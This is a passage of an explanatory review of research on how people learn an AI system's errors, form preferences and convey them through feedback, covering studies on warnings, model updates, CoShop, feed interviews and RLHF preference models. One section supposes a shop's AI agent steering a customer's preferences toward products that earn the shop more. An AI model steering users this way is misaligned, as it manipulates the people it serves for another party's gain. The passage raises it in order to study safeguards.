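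Users don't need to remember where the system fails if the interface alerts them when they reach a case it tends to handle poorly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with behaviour descriptions, which are short statements of how an AI performs on a particular group of cases.

Researchers recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked without AI, 25 worked with it, and 25 worked with it and saw descriptions of its accuracy on difficult items. The researchers wrote the "AI" answers themselves so that they could control the errors. Each person saw 30 items. Twenty were ordinary, and the AI got only one of them wrong. The other ten came from two difficult groups, on which the AI was right 40% and 20% of the time. When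 one of those ten came up, the people given descriptions saw a line such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

People who saw the descriptions judged reviews and identified birds more accurately than people without AI. But they were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who had the AI without the descriptions. Accuracy on satellite images did not differ overall between conditions, probably because people were right about 90% of the time without AI.

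The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People could tell the birds apart without AI, did worse when they saw the AI's mistaken answers, and recovered when a description warned them. In the fake-review task, people did no better on the groups of reviews with warnings. They improved on the reviews without warnings, where they relied more on the AI, perhaps because the lack of a warning reassured them.

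Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people judging reviews didn't know what to do once they learned that the AI was probably wrong. The only possible answers were "truthful" and "deceptive", so when the AI was right 20% of the time, the opposite answer would have been right 80% of the time. People don't necessarily act on a percentage even when it implies a simple action, so a description may need to state the action as well.

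The descriptions did not change how much people trusted the AI or how helpful they found it, even where they changed what people did. A company that evaluates its warnings by asking users how they feel could miss this effect. The study's interface also recognised each difficult case for people, which made their job easier than it would be with most products. Cabrera and colleagues advise designers to limit such descriptions to failures that are common or serious, since people begin to ignore alerts they see all the time.

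### Doubt expressed answer by answer

An LLM can also add its own warning to an answer, for example by writing that it isn't sure. This could spare the clerk from learning about types A and B, but only if the system expresses more doubt when it is wrong than when it is right. If it sounds equally hesitant about every answer, its warnings help her no more than an average does.

By default, LLMs' answers tend to sound more reliable than they are. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in LLM answers with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

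The researchers then changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. People made more accurate estimates and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The second improvement is more valuable, because general scepticism alone would have lowered the average estimate. But it depends on the model's internal confidence being a good indicator of whether its answers are right.

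The wording a system uses to express doubt matters too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine based on an LLM. When its answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers themselves. An exploratory analysis suggested that they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, but still some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

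Kim and colleagues later examined other features of answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on the LLM whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the LLM gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. These results fit the findings on explanation length and suggest that details mostly persuade users unless they can check them, in which case the details help.

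### Standing disclaimers

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. The notice is true, but it appears beside good and bad answers alike, and the clerk would learn less from it than from the figure of 86%. The research on alert fatigue that Cabrera and colleagues cite also gives reason to expect that people soon stop noticing it.

A warning inside an answer can be more selective, but such warnings have become rare in medicine, one of the areas where mistakes matter most. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions). They measured how often the answers included a medical disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not a substitute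 for a doctor. The rate fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images.

The study counted warnings but did not measure whether patients acted on them, so it doesn't show how much protection patients have lost. Some of the old disclaimers were probably boilerplate. Medical answers have also improved since 2022, which gives companies a defence for dropping warnings that annoyed people. But a better model still makes some mistakes, and its users have fewer chances to discover them for themselves. Users may ignore a disclaimer that appears on every answer, so it would be more useful on only the answers most likely to be wrong, which brings back the problem of getting the system to identify those answers.

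### When the boundary moves

What users learn about a system's errors can become false when its developer changes the system. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and over a year the doctor learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes about elderly patients. The doctor could miss these mistakes because she has stopped checking the predictions for those patients.

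To test this, workers played 150 rounds of the assembly-line game with Marvin. Marvin was 80% accurate at first, so a worker who always accepted its answers would break even on average. After 75 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the update introduced no new errors. For instance, if Marvin had been wrong about blue squares, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. These workers earned more than they would have without an update. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right, and they earned less than workers whose Marvin never improved. Their results levelled off again once they had learned the new pattern.

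The same thing could happen to the insurance clerk. Suppose an update raises her system's average accuracy from 86% to 91%, with about 90% on type A claims and 95% on type B. If she keeps accepting its answers on A and deciding B alone, her overall accuracy falls from 92% to 88%. She can raise it to 91% by accepting all the system's answers, but first she has to find out that the system has changed.

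Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score for updates:

compatibility = *cases that both versions get right* ÷ *cases that the old version got right*

A compatibility score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors. The researchers trained simple models on 200 examples to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, then retrained them on 5,000. All the retrained models performed better, but their scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the low end, the new model got wrong 60% of the cases that the old model had got right. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a drastic update, so real products may well score higher.

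Developers can reduce the damage by adding a penalty for new errors during training:

total loss = *ordinary loss* + λ × *loss on cases the old version got right*

A larger λ makes the update more compatible. In the simulations, developers could gain some compatibility with very little loss of accuracy, but the loss grew as the update neared full compatibility. The researchers tested this on small models with a single task each, where the cases the old version got right are easy to list.

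LLM users have had a lot to relearn. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Someone who stays with one product sees fewer changes, because the lead can pass between companies. But someone who always switches to the best available model would barely have learned where one model fails before starting on the next, and onboarding that takes months to prepare would be out of date by the time it was ready.

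Developers could reuse parts of Mozannar and colleagues' method after updating a model. The test examples and people's unaided answers stay the same, so a developer could run the new model on those examples and use the algorithm to search for new regions. People would still have to take the new lessons and unlearn the old ones.

Two guidelines in the table that Anderson and colleagues reproduce address this problem. Guideline 14 is to update and adapt cautiously, and Guideline 18 is to announce changes. Participants who read about such announcements liked them, but that doesn't show that a notice would correct what users believe. Bansal and colleagues' experiment didn't test this either, because its groups differed in the update they received, not in what they were told about it.

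The wording of the update notice would probably affect how the clerk uses the system. "Now more accurate" would be true, but it would encourage her to keep trusting the system on type A claims, where it has become worse. From "Better on type B claims, slightly worse on type A", she would know to change her habits. To write the second notice, a company has to run both versions on the same cases, look at those the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and be willing to publish what it finds.

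## Helping people form preferences they do not yet have

Some users understand a system accurately but still do not know what they want from it. For example, they may never have considered whether they want a shared to-do list or a private one.

### Answers made up on the spot

Many psychologists doubt the common assumption in economics that people choose by consulting a ranking of options they already have in their heads. Fischhoff (1991) and Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) argued that people often construct a preference as they choose, from what they have seen and learned by then. Some of the best-known evidence comes from experiments on gambles that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published from 1971 on. Many people chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, and then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. People with a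 fixed ranking would have favored the same bet both times.

Clarifying questions can fail when the user has not yet formed a preference. Suppose an assistant asks whether a to-do app should store its data on the phone or on a server. A user who has never thought about storage may say they don't know, or may pick one just to move on. The second response is worse because the assistant will treat an arbitrary answer as an instruction.

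People do hold some preferences in advance. Most shoppers know roughly what they can afford, and someone who finds wool itchy already has an opinion about wool jumpers.

### Wanting less because less seems possible

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. People stop wanting what they believe they can't have, usually without noticing. He distinguished this from learning. Someone who has tried both city and country life and prefers the country will probably go on preferring it wherever they live, but a preference that comes from having no alternative tends to reverse once the alternative appears.

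The belief is enough to produce the effect, even when it is false. A user who wrongly thinks that an assistant can build only single-user apps may stop wishing for a list her household can share and come to think that private lists are tidier anyway. If the developer surveys her, she will sincerely say that she prefers private lists, and the developer will see little demand for sharing. Elster's argument is philosophical and this example is invented, so it is unclear how often people adapt to AI systems in this way. But the argument is a reason to correct people's beliefs about a system before asking what they want from it. The developer could also check for the effect by telling the user that shared lists are possible and asking her again.

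### CoPref and the hiking boots

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, turned the idea of constructed preferences into a formal model called CoPref. It describes a person talking to an AI agent that will recommend something, such as a pair of boots. The boots differ on a set of features, *F*. The person has a target, *x\**, which is the item that would suit them, and their preferred value for each feature is the value the target has. But they may not be aware of all these preferences. The features on which they have formed a preference by turn *t* make up their preference state, *S*ₜ, which starts small and can only grow:

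*S*₁ ⊆ *S*₂ ⊆ ... ⊆ *F*

Most earlier tests of such agents assumed an expert user who has every feature in mind from the start. An agent does best with that user by asking as many questions as it can. In CoPref, questions make the user aware of only some features.

| Kind of feature | What the person needs in order to form a preference | What unlocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Nothing more | A question, an example or an explanation |
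| Experience | To see real options | An example |
| Credence | Knowledge of the subject | An explanation |

The names come from economics, where they describe how easily buyers can judge a product's qualities. Saracay and colleagues expect the same feature to fall into different kinds for different people, depending on what each person knows.

Their example is an inexperienced hiker who gives the agent her size, budget and favourite colour. She doesn't know that boots can run narrow or wide, or that the depth of the lugs (the rubber studs on the sole) affects which ground she can walk on safely. Suppose that for her width is an experience feature and lug depth a credence feature. Her state begins as {size, price, colour}, and the conversation might go like this:

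1. The agent asks what lug depth she wants. She has no answer, so her state stays the same.
2. The agent shows her two boots and points out that one is wider. She realises that her shoes usually pinch, and adds width.
3. The agent explains that deep lugs grip better in mud. She plans to walk on wet hills, so she adds lug depth.

The agent can now search on five features instead of three, and the hiker can judge its recommendations better. If two boots on the final list differ only in their lugs, a hiker who never had the explanation can only choose between them at random.

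To check the model against real people, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 participants to imagine shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, such as neckline and material, people could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. People went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation. Only gender was the same kind of feature for everyone.

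These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers counted a preference as unlocked if the person then typed anything into the answer box, so an arbitrary answer counted as much as a considered one. Participants also chose which kind of help to get, so the study can't show that an explanation would have failed where an example worked. They were mostly under 30, and the researchers recruited them by word of mouth.

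### Agents that search well and teach little

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark that pairs AI agents with simulated CoPref shoppers. It has three catalogues (H&M clothes, films and books), with 100 shoppers for each. Each shopper is based on a real person's history, and the target is the last item that person bought or rated highly. In up to five turns of conversation, the agent can ask up to 20 questions and show up to ten items. It then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. A language model playing the shopper picks one, using only the preferences that the conversation has unlocked, and the pair succeeds if the pick is the target.

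Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% on average when it received all the shopper's preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to work with a CoPref shopper for five turns. No model passed 56% on any catalogue in the five-turn condition. The first column of figures in the table shows averages over the three catalogues.

| Model | Share of preferences formed | Right item, clothes | Right item, films | Right item, books |
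|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44% | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29% | 26% | 23% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 33% | 15% | 1% |

GPT-4.1 mini is the oldest and one of the smallest of these models, yet it did best on films and books and helped shoppers form the most preferences. It typically used all five turns, whereas GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two, apparently to start searching sooner. Having to converse explains only part of GPT-5.2's difficulty, because it averaged 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question and 27.7% with CoPref shoppers.

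The agents' instructions summarised the three kinds of feature, but none of the models offered technical explanations unprompted, so the credence features stayed locked. The agents' examples often taught shoppers nothing, because they described items by repeating what the shopper had already asked for. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to ask the shopper to confirm something they had already said clearly.

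More complete descriptions improved results without a change of model. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of its examples with complete ones from the catalogue, the share of preferences formed rose from 44% to 61%, and accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. But the clothes catalogue has 77 features, and a real shopper would not read that many for every sweater.

Saracay and colleagues acknowledge two simplifications in CoPref: one suitable message is enough to form a preference, and people never forget or revise their preferences. Both make simulated shoppers easier to help than real ones. The way the researchers classified features probably makes them harder to help. They classified the features for each shopper from past choices, counting a feature as credence if its value was rare in the catalogue or one the person had tended not to choose. By that rule, the author's name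 was a credence feature for all 100 book shoppers, which implausibly implies that none of them could name a favourite author without being taught something first. The low scores on books therefore deserve little weight. Newer versions of the models have also been released since.

The fixed target matters more for the theory. A CoPref shopper has a right answer from the start, and the conversation only reveals it. That fits the hiker, whose feet are wide whether or not she has thought about it. It fits less well with a person choosing between a shared list and a private one, who may have no existing answer to reveal.

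### Interviewing people about their social media feeds

Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, tested similar help on real people. They asked 400 US adults to describe a custom feed of posts from the social network BlueSky, and then to describe it again. A randomly chosen half wrote the second description themselves, with instructions to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel while reading it and what to leave out. The other half answered questions from an interviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-5.

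The interviewer asked one question at a time, usually with examples. It first asked what the feed was for, then which topics belonged in it, and finally about qualities such as tone. After each answer, participants rated how much that preference mattered. The interviewer then wrote the new description. Each participant received two feeds in random order, one for each description, and rated the top 20 posts in both.

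Among people who were interviewed, 48% preferred the new feed and 29% preferred the old one. Among those who only wrote instructions, 33% preferred the new feed and 28% the old, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Interviewed people liked 56% of the posts in the new feed and 50% in the old, and disliked 22% and 28%, respectively. They also found the process slightly less frustrating than those who only wrote instructions.

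The instructions covered many of the same topics as the interview, so being told to think about what you want doesn't seem to be enough. People may need concrete options to react to. But the interviewer also wrote the final description, and did so at length, turning one person's short request for unbiased news into a page of scoring rules. Some of the improvement may have come from those rules. Popowski and colleagues point out that people may also have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured the one they had worked on longer.

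Not every answer involved a new preference. One sports fan had asked for scores and trade rumours without naming a sport. When the interviewer asked, they listed American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts, and they were pleased with the new feed because the first had been mostly soccer. They presumably already knew they didn't want soccer. A person is more likely to have never considered whether updates should be strictly factual or allow some fan excitement.

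The interview also seems to have made people harder to please. Those who were interviewed rated even their original feeds lower than the other group rated theirs.

Its main failing was that its descriptions were too narrow. People gave answers on points they didn't much care about, and the system then enforced those answers. Some participants called the new feed repetitive. One who wanted Star Wars posts got some unrelated ones, apparently because minor requirements had diluted the main one. The interviewer also had no information about which posts were available, so people could specify feeds that those posts couldn't fill.

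Based on this, Popowski and colleagues recommend that systems show people what they can deliver, by giving representative examples, warning when two wishes rarely go together and suggesting the nearest thing available. They also recommend letting people mark a preference as tentative or say "not sure", and giving such answers less weight. The researchers did not test a system that followed all of this advice. Their own interviewer accepted "no preference" as an answer and asked how much each preference mattered, but still produced feeds that were too narrow, so a "not sure" button may not be enough.

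### Standards that shift with the results

The feed study measured preferences before and after an interview, but seeing finished work can also change what people want. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine developers judge a language model's attempts to pick out the names of people, companies and other things from tweets. The developers marked outputs as good or bad while a tool called EvalGen wrote automatic checks to match their criteria. They had to grade some outputs before they knew what their criteria were.

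Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift. Some developers wanted new criteria when they saw an unexpected kind of error. Some also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept outputs whose entries were mostly proper nouns. Another, unsure how to treat hashtags, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

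When the developers accepted "most" instead of "all", they may have been sensibly correcting a rule that was too strict. They may also have lowered their standards to what the model could manage, an adaptive preference of the kind Elster calls "sour grapes". Showing them flawless output from a better model would help distinguish the two explanations, because developers who had lowered their standards should then go back to requiring "all".

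Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, since they depend on the outputs people see. Their study had only nine participants and short sessions, so this is more an argument than a finding. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises a related doubt about whether people's criteria really change or only reflect the outputs in front of them. In that study, some themes became less common when people wrote criteria while reviewing outputs, perhaps because the outputs narrowed their attention. It may therefore be best to ask users what they want both before and after they see a draft.

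People's criteria sometimes drift because a concrete case reminds them of something they already knew. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), for example, people used an LLM-based tool to score a set of cases. One participant, who was scoring patients, already had a criterion for blood loss and added one for age after noticing that blood loss is more dangerous for children.

Shifting standards also make it hard to tell whether a system has improved. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) corrects for this by having people rate the same control ideas on two occasions, then subtracting each person's change on those ideas from their later ratings of the AI's ideas. If someone rates the control ideas one point lower the second time, a new AI idea that scores the same as an old one counts as one point better.

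### Asking the public before and after it is informed

Companies also have to settle some questions for all their users at once, such as whether a chatbot may draw on past conversations without telling them. In an ordinary opinion poll on that question, many people will make up an answer on the spot. A deliberative poll surveys people, gives them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then surveys them again.

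Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a Community Forum on chatbot behaviour in October 2023, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants spent a weekend on 38 proposals, reading arguments for and against each one, discussing them in small video groups and putting questions to panels of competing experts. The table gives their views on letting chatbots use past conversations even if the user is not informed.

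| Country | Opposed, before | Opposed, after | Don't know, before | Don't know, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42.6% | 56.9% | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| Germany | 49.4% | 62.1% | 8.7% | 2.8% |
| Spain | 36.2% | 47.2% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| United States | 35.7% | 51.8% | 10.4% | 3.9% |

"Don't know" answers became less common on most of the proposals, though people didn't always end up with a firm view. When Germans considered whether entertainment chatbots should favour edgy replies, "don't know" answers fell from 19.2% to 5.3%, while the share of answers in the middle of the scale rose by more than half as much.

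Participants also learned about what chatbots get wrong. The share of Germans who could say what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate, or make things up, rose from 39.5% to 60.0%. The rise was smaller in the other three countries, and only 7.4 points in Brazil. When more people correctly answered a question with one right answer, fewer tended to answer "don't know", so Chang and colleagues think people were learning something new more often than dropping a false belief.

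Before-and-after figures can't show that the deliberation caused the changes, because taking the same survey twice might also shift answers. The organisers therefore surveyed 1,108 people who did not deliberate. But only 39% of the people invited to the event took part, while 74% of the comparison group completed the second survey. People willing to give up a weekend may differ from the comparison group in other ways, which makes it harder to attribute differences in their answers to the deliberation.

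Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on a more recent forum, in which 503 people in the United States and India met online in November 2025 to discuss AI agents. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies backed the forum. Participants were wary of agents for medical and financial tasks but more open to them with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it. Their preferences thus depended on which safeguards they thought agents would have. They also wanted agents to ask users about their culture instead of inferring it from their location or language, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*.

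These events are expensive. Simulated participants would be much cheaper, but they don't yet seem to be a good substitute. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) recreated a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, using simulated citizens based on the records of real respondents. The simulation matched neither the panel's opening opinions nor how those opinions changed. This result is also a reason to be cautious about CoShop's simulated shoppers, although using a list of known preferences to pick a sweater is a much narrower task.

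### Whoever supplies the examples

If people form their preferences from the examples they see, whoever chooses the examples can steer those preferences. A shop's agent might explain lug depth to a hiker because she needs to know about it, or because boots with deep lugs earn the shop more. She can't easily tell which, since she didn't know about lugs to begin with. This kind of steering changes what she wants, whereas training people to fit a preference model is meant to change only how they express their preferences.

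The feed study gives the worry some support. Participants often repeated the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. Popowski and colleagues think this may have saved people effort. People may also have accepted the first reasonable suggestion. CoShop can't resolve the question because its shoppers' targets are fixed, so no agent can change what they want.

People are still influenced when they aren't shown examples, though. Popowski and colleagues argue that people who describe a feed unaided tend to think in topics and keywords, because the platforms they know seem to work that way. A hiker who gets no help from the agent may follow an advertisement or copy what her friend wears. The shop's agent differs from these influences because it both has a stake in her answer and can use the conversation to push for the one it favors.

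Safeguards can limit that power. Popowski and colleagues want systems to present suggestions as provisional, and to let people compare alternatives and revise earlier answers before the system does anything costly. The hiker's agent could show her both deep and shallow lugs, make the case for each, and let her change her mind before she pays. Deliberative polls also rely on outside reviewers. At the 2025 forum, academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. One boot purchase is too small to justify such a review, but a large retailer could ask an independent body to review the explanations its agent gives thousands of times a day.

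There is little evidence on how well any of this prevents steering. A chance to revise helps only people who suspect something needs revising, and even balanced materials direct attention to some questions over others. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), participants in online discussions about AI assistants became more likely to say that the public has useful insight into how assistants should answer difficult questions. They may have learned this from one another, or been persuaded by taking part in a project built on that idea.

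A direct test would randomly assign people to two groups, show each group different but equally accurate and relevant examples, and compare what they want. If the groups differ, each could see the other's examples and answer again. If their preferences then converged, that would suggest that a wider range of examples undoes most of the steering. A lasting gap would mean that the first examples people see matter most.

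## Showing users which actions express which preferences

Even users who know exactly what they want have to convey it to the system, and many systems learn more from what people do than from what they write. A listener may skip a song halfway through because they dislike it, or because they love it and have already heard it twice that morning. How a music service treats the skip depends on its preference model, and users seldom know the assumptions built into that model, so they have to guess what their choices will convey.

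Many users then act on their guesses. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports a lab experiment in which people behaved differently depending on what they had learned about how a recommendation algorithm worked and whether it would personalise their results. Older participants adapted too, though one might expect them to think less about algorithms. When asked about real platforms, around 47% of people clearly described adapting their behaviour, 28% said they didn't, and the rest gave ambiguous answers. Some wanted to help the algorithm, while others wanted to hide things from it.

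Adapting to an algorithm is sensible, but it makes users' behaviour harder to interpret. A man who loves a cheesy pop song might never play it because he fears the service will then offer him nothing else. His listening history would look like that of someone with no interest in the song. He may also be wrong about the algorithm and be avoiding the song needlessly.

### One choice, two interpretations

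Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people see two examples of behaviour and pick the better one. From many such picks, an algorithm estimates a reward function, a rule that scores each step or outcome to represent what the person wants. The estimate depends on how the algorithm assumes people compare the examples. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied two main assumptions, partial return and regret, in simple driving games.

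Suppose a van loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for collecting a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal, which ends the game. It starts four moves from the goal. On path A, it makes three moves towards the goal and stops one move short. On path B, it makes three moves away from it and collects a coin on the last square.

The *partial return* of a path is the sum of the rewards along it. Path A has a partial return of −3. Path B has −2, because the coin makes up for one of the moves.

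*Regret* measures how far a path falls short of the best the van could have done. Let *V\**(*s*) be the highest total the van can still earn from square *s*. In a game without chance,

regret = *V\**(start) − (partial return + *V\**(end))

The best total from the start is 46, which is 50 for the goal minus four moves.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −2 |
| Best total still available from the end of the path | 49 | 43 |
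| Best possible final score | 46 | 41 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |

Each preference model converts the difference between the two paths into a probability with the logistic function, logistic(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). A difference of zero gives 0.5, and larger differences give probabilities closer to 0 or 1.

Partial return: *P*(A preferred to B) = logistic(return of A − return of B) = logistic(−1) ≈ 0.27

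Regret: *P*(A preferred to B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A) = logistic(5) ≈ 0.99

An algorithm that assumes partial return predicts that people will choose B with a probability of 0.73, while one that assumes regret predicts that they will almost certainly choose A.

An algorithm that assumes partial return can draw the wrong conclusion from a choice. Say a person picks A because it heads for the goal. Both paths have three moves, so under partial return they differ only in B's coin, and the algorithm lowers its estimate of the coin's value. After enough choices like this one, it could train the van to avoid coins that the person would have been glad to have. An algorithm that assumes regret also considers the rest of the journey. Reaching the goal takes four moves in total by way of A, and ten by way of B, which also yields a coin. The algorithm correctly infers that the person would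 rather avoid six extra moves than collect a coin.

Chance complicates the comparison. If two people buy the same lottery ticket and one of them wins, partial return ranks the winner's result higher. Regret compares each decision with the best one available at the time, so it ranks the two equally, since both made the same poor purchase. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested a third model, change in expected return:

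change in expected return = (partial return + *V\**(end)) − *V\**(start)

Here *V\** is the average total the player can expect by making the best decisions. This model ranks the lottery winner higher because the winner ends up better off. In games without chance, it ranks paths in the same order as regret does.

Most RLHF research assumes partial return, which makes the learning simpler. But earlier research by Knox and others found that regret predicted people's choices better. The choice of model makes little difference for a chatbot trained on single replies, but it matters for systems that act over many steps, where a stretch that looks poor may be part of a good plan.

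### Training people to fit the algorithm

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the algorithm's preference model, although the obvious remedy is to make the model more realistic. They first taught every participant the point values of a delivery game, so the researchers knew what each person was supposed to want. Then they tried three interventions.

The first method was to display the relevant number beside each path. Partial returns were shown to 39people, regret to 43, and neither to 42, and each person judged between 35 and 50 pairs of paths. Nobody told them to use the numbers. No real product could copy this method, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the algorithm is trying to learn. But the experiment does show how much people's judgments change when they can see the information.

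The second was a course of lessons, with ten people in each group and 50 pairs per person. The partial-return group learned to calculate a path's "score so far" and practised on three paths. They judged six pairs without guidance, studied the rule and a worked example, and judged six more with feedback. After a warning about how not to choose, they judged a final six. The regret group took the same course on the "biggest possible final score", the third row of the table above. When two paths start from the same square, the one with the higher possible final score also has the lower regret.

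The third intervention changed only the wording of the question and was tested on nine people per group. The comparison group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The others were asked either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which corresponds to partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which corresponds to regret.

The next table gives the share of choices that matched the rule the researchers were aiming for. The last column compares the reward functions the algorithm then learned by how often they led to near-perfect play.

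| Intervention | Rule | Match without it | Match with it | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Displayed numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Lessons, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Lessons, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Lessons, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
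| Lessons, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| New wording | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| New wording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

In every experiment, the preferences of people who received no intervention matched regret more often than partial return. This helps explain why the lessons and the new wording moved people further towards partial return than towards regret, since they started further from it. It is also a reason to change the algorithm first. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that no model will ever describe people perfectly, and developers may have good reasons to use a simpler one.

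Lessons on regret did not carry over to a new game, in which people guided a spaceship and the points were different. The researchers attribute this to fatigue. The regret group found it harder to stay focused than the partial-return group did, and rated themselves worse at working out the number they had learned. But their average difficulty in focusing was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"), which doesn't suggest exhaustion. The algorithm learned better rewards from the regret group's choices than from the comparison group's, even though the regret group's choices fitted regret no better. With ten people per group, the improvement may be partly due to chance.

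The partial-return lessons in the original game failed for a different reason. People followed the rule, but the algorithm still learned worse rewards. Most pairs compared two paths of three moves each. Adding a point to the reward for every move would raise both totals by three and leave the comparison unchanged, so the algorithm could not learn from these pairs whether moving costs a point or earns one. If moving earned a point, the best strategy might be to drive around for ever. Pairs in which one path reaches the goal early help to rule this out, but the lesson experiment had too few of them. When the researchers added 50 artificial pairs of this kind, the learned rewards improved. The paper concludes that all the training led to better rewards, but its table of results contradicts this.

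Wording can also push people towards the wrong rule. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to a random exit, the researchers asked ten people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to encourage choices based on change in expected return. The question had no significant effect in that direction, but it significantly shifted choices towards regret. A designer who rewords a feedback button could cause a similar unintended shift but, unlike the researchers, wouldn't know the true rewards and so would have trouble noticing.

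The percentages are weaker evidence about ordinary users than they appear. The researchers removed 19 of 49 people from the lesson experiment and 33 of 60 from the wording experiment, for failing a comprehension test or preferring a path on which the van hit a sheep, the worst outcome in the game, so the people who remained were unusually attentive. The lesson groups also answered questions such as "which path has the highest score so far?", while the comparison group answered a different one, so part of the lessons' effect may have come from the wording. The statistical tests treated every choice as separate evidence, though 50 choices by one person are less informative than 50 choices by different people.

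### Feedback buttons on real feeds

A video site doesn't teach users how it models their preferences, and the short labels on its buttons are ambiguous. Someone who clicks "Not interested" on a video about a celebrity's divorce might want to avoid that video, that channel, that celebrity or celebrity news in general.

For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), the Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's buttons using data from nearly 23,000 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, for comparison, none. Mozilla then estimated what share of unwanted recommendations, meaning videos similar to the rejected one, each kind of feedback prevented. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12%, and "Not interested"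 11%.

YouTube responded that its controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, since that could create echo chambers. If so, the buttons may have worked as intended while users misunderstood what they were for. A person who clicks "Not interested" to get rid of a topic, on a site that treats the click as feedback on one video, is in the same position as the person who chose path A and taught the algorithm to avoid coins.

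A later audit, *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), found the same button much more effective. Liu, Wu and Resnick created automated accounts that each watched many videos on one topic and then repeatedly used one method to get rid of it. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average. None of the methods had much effect on the recommendations beside a video that was playing.

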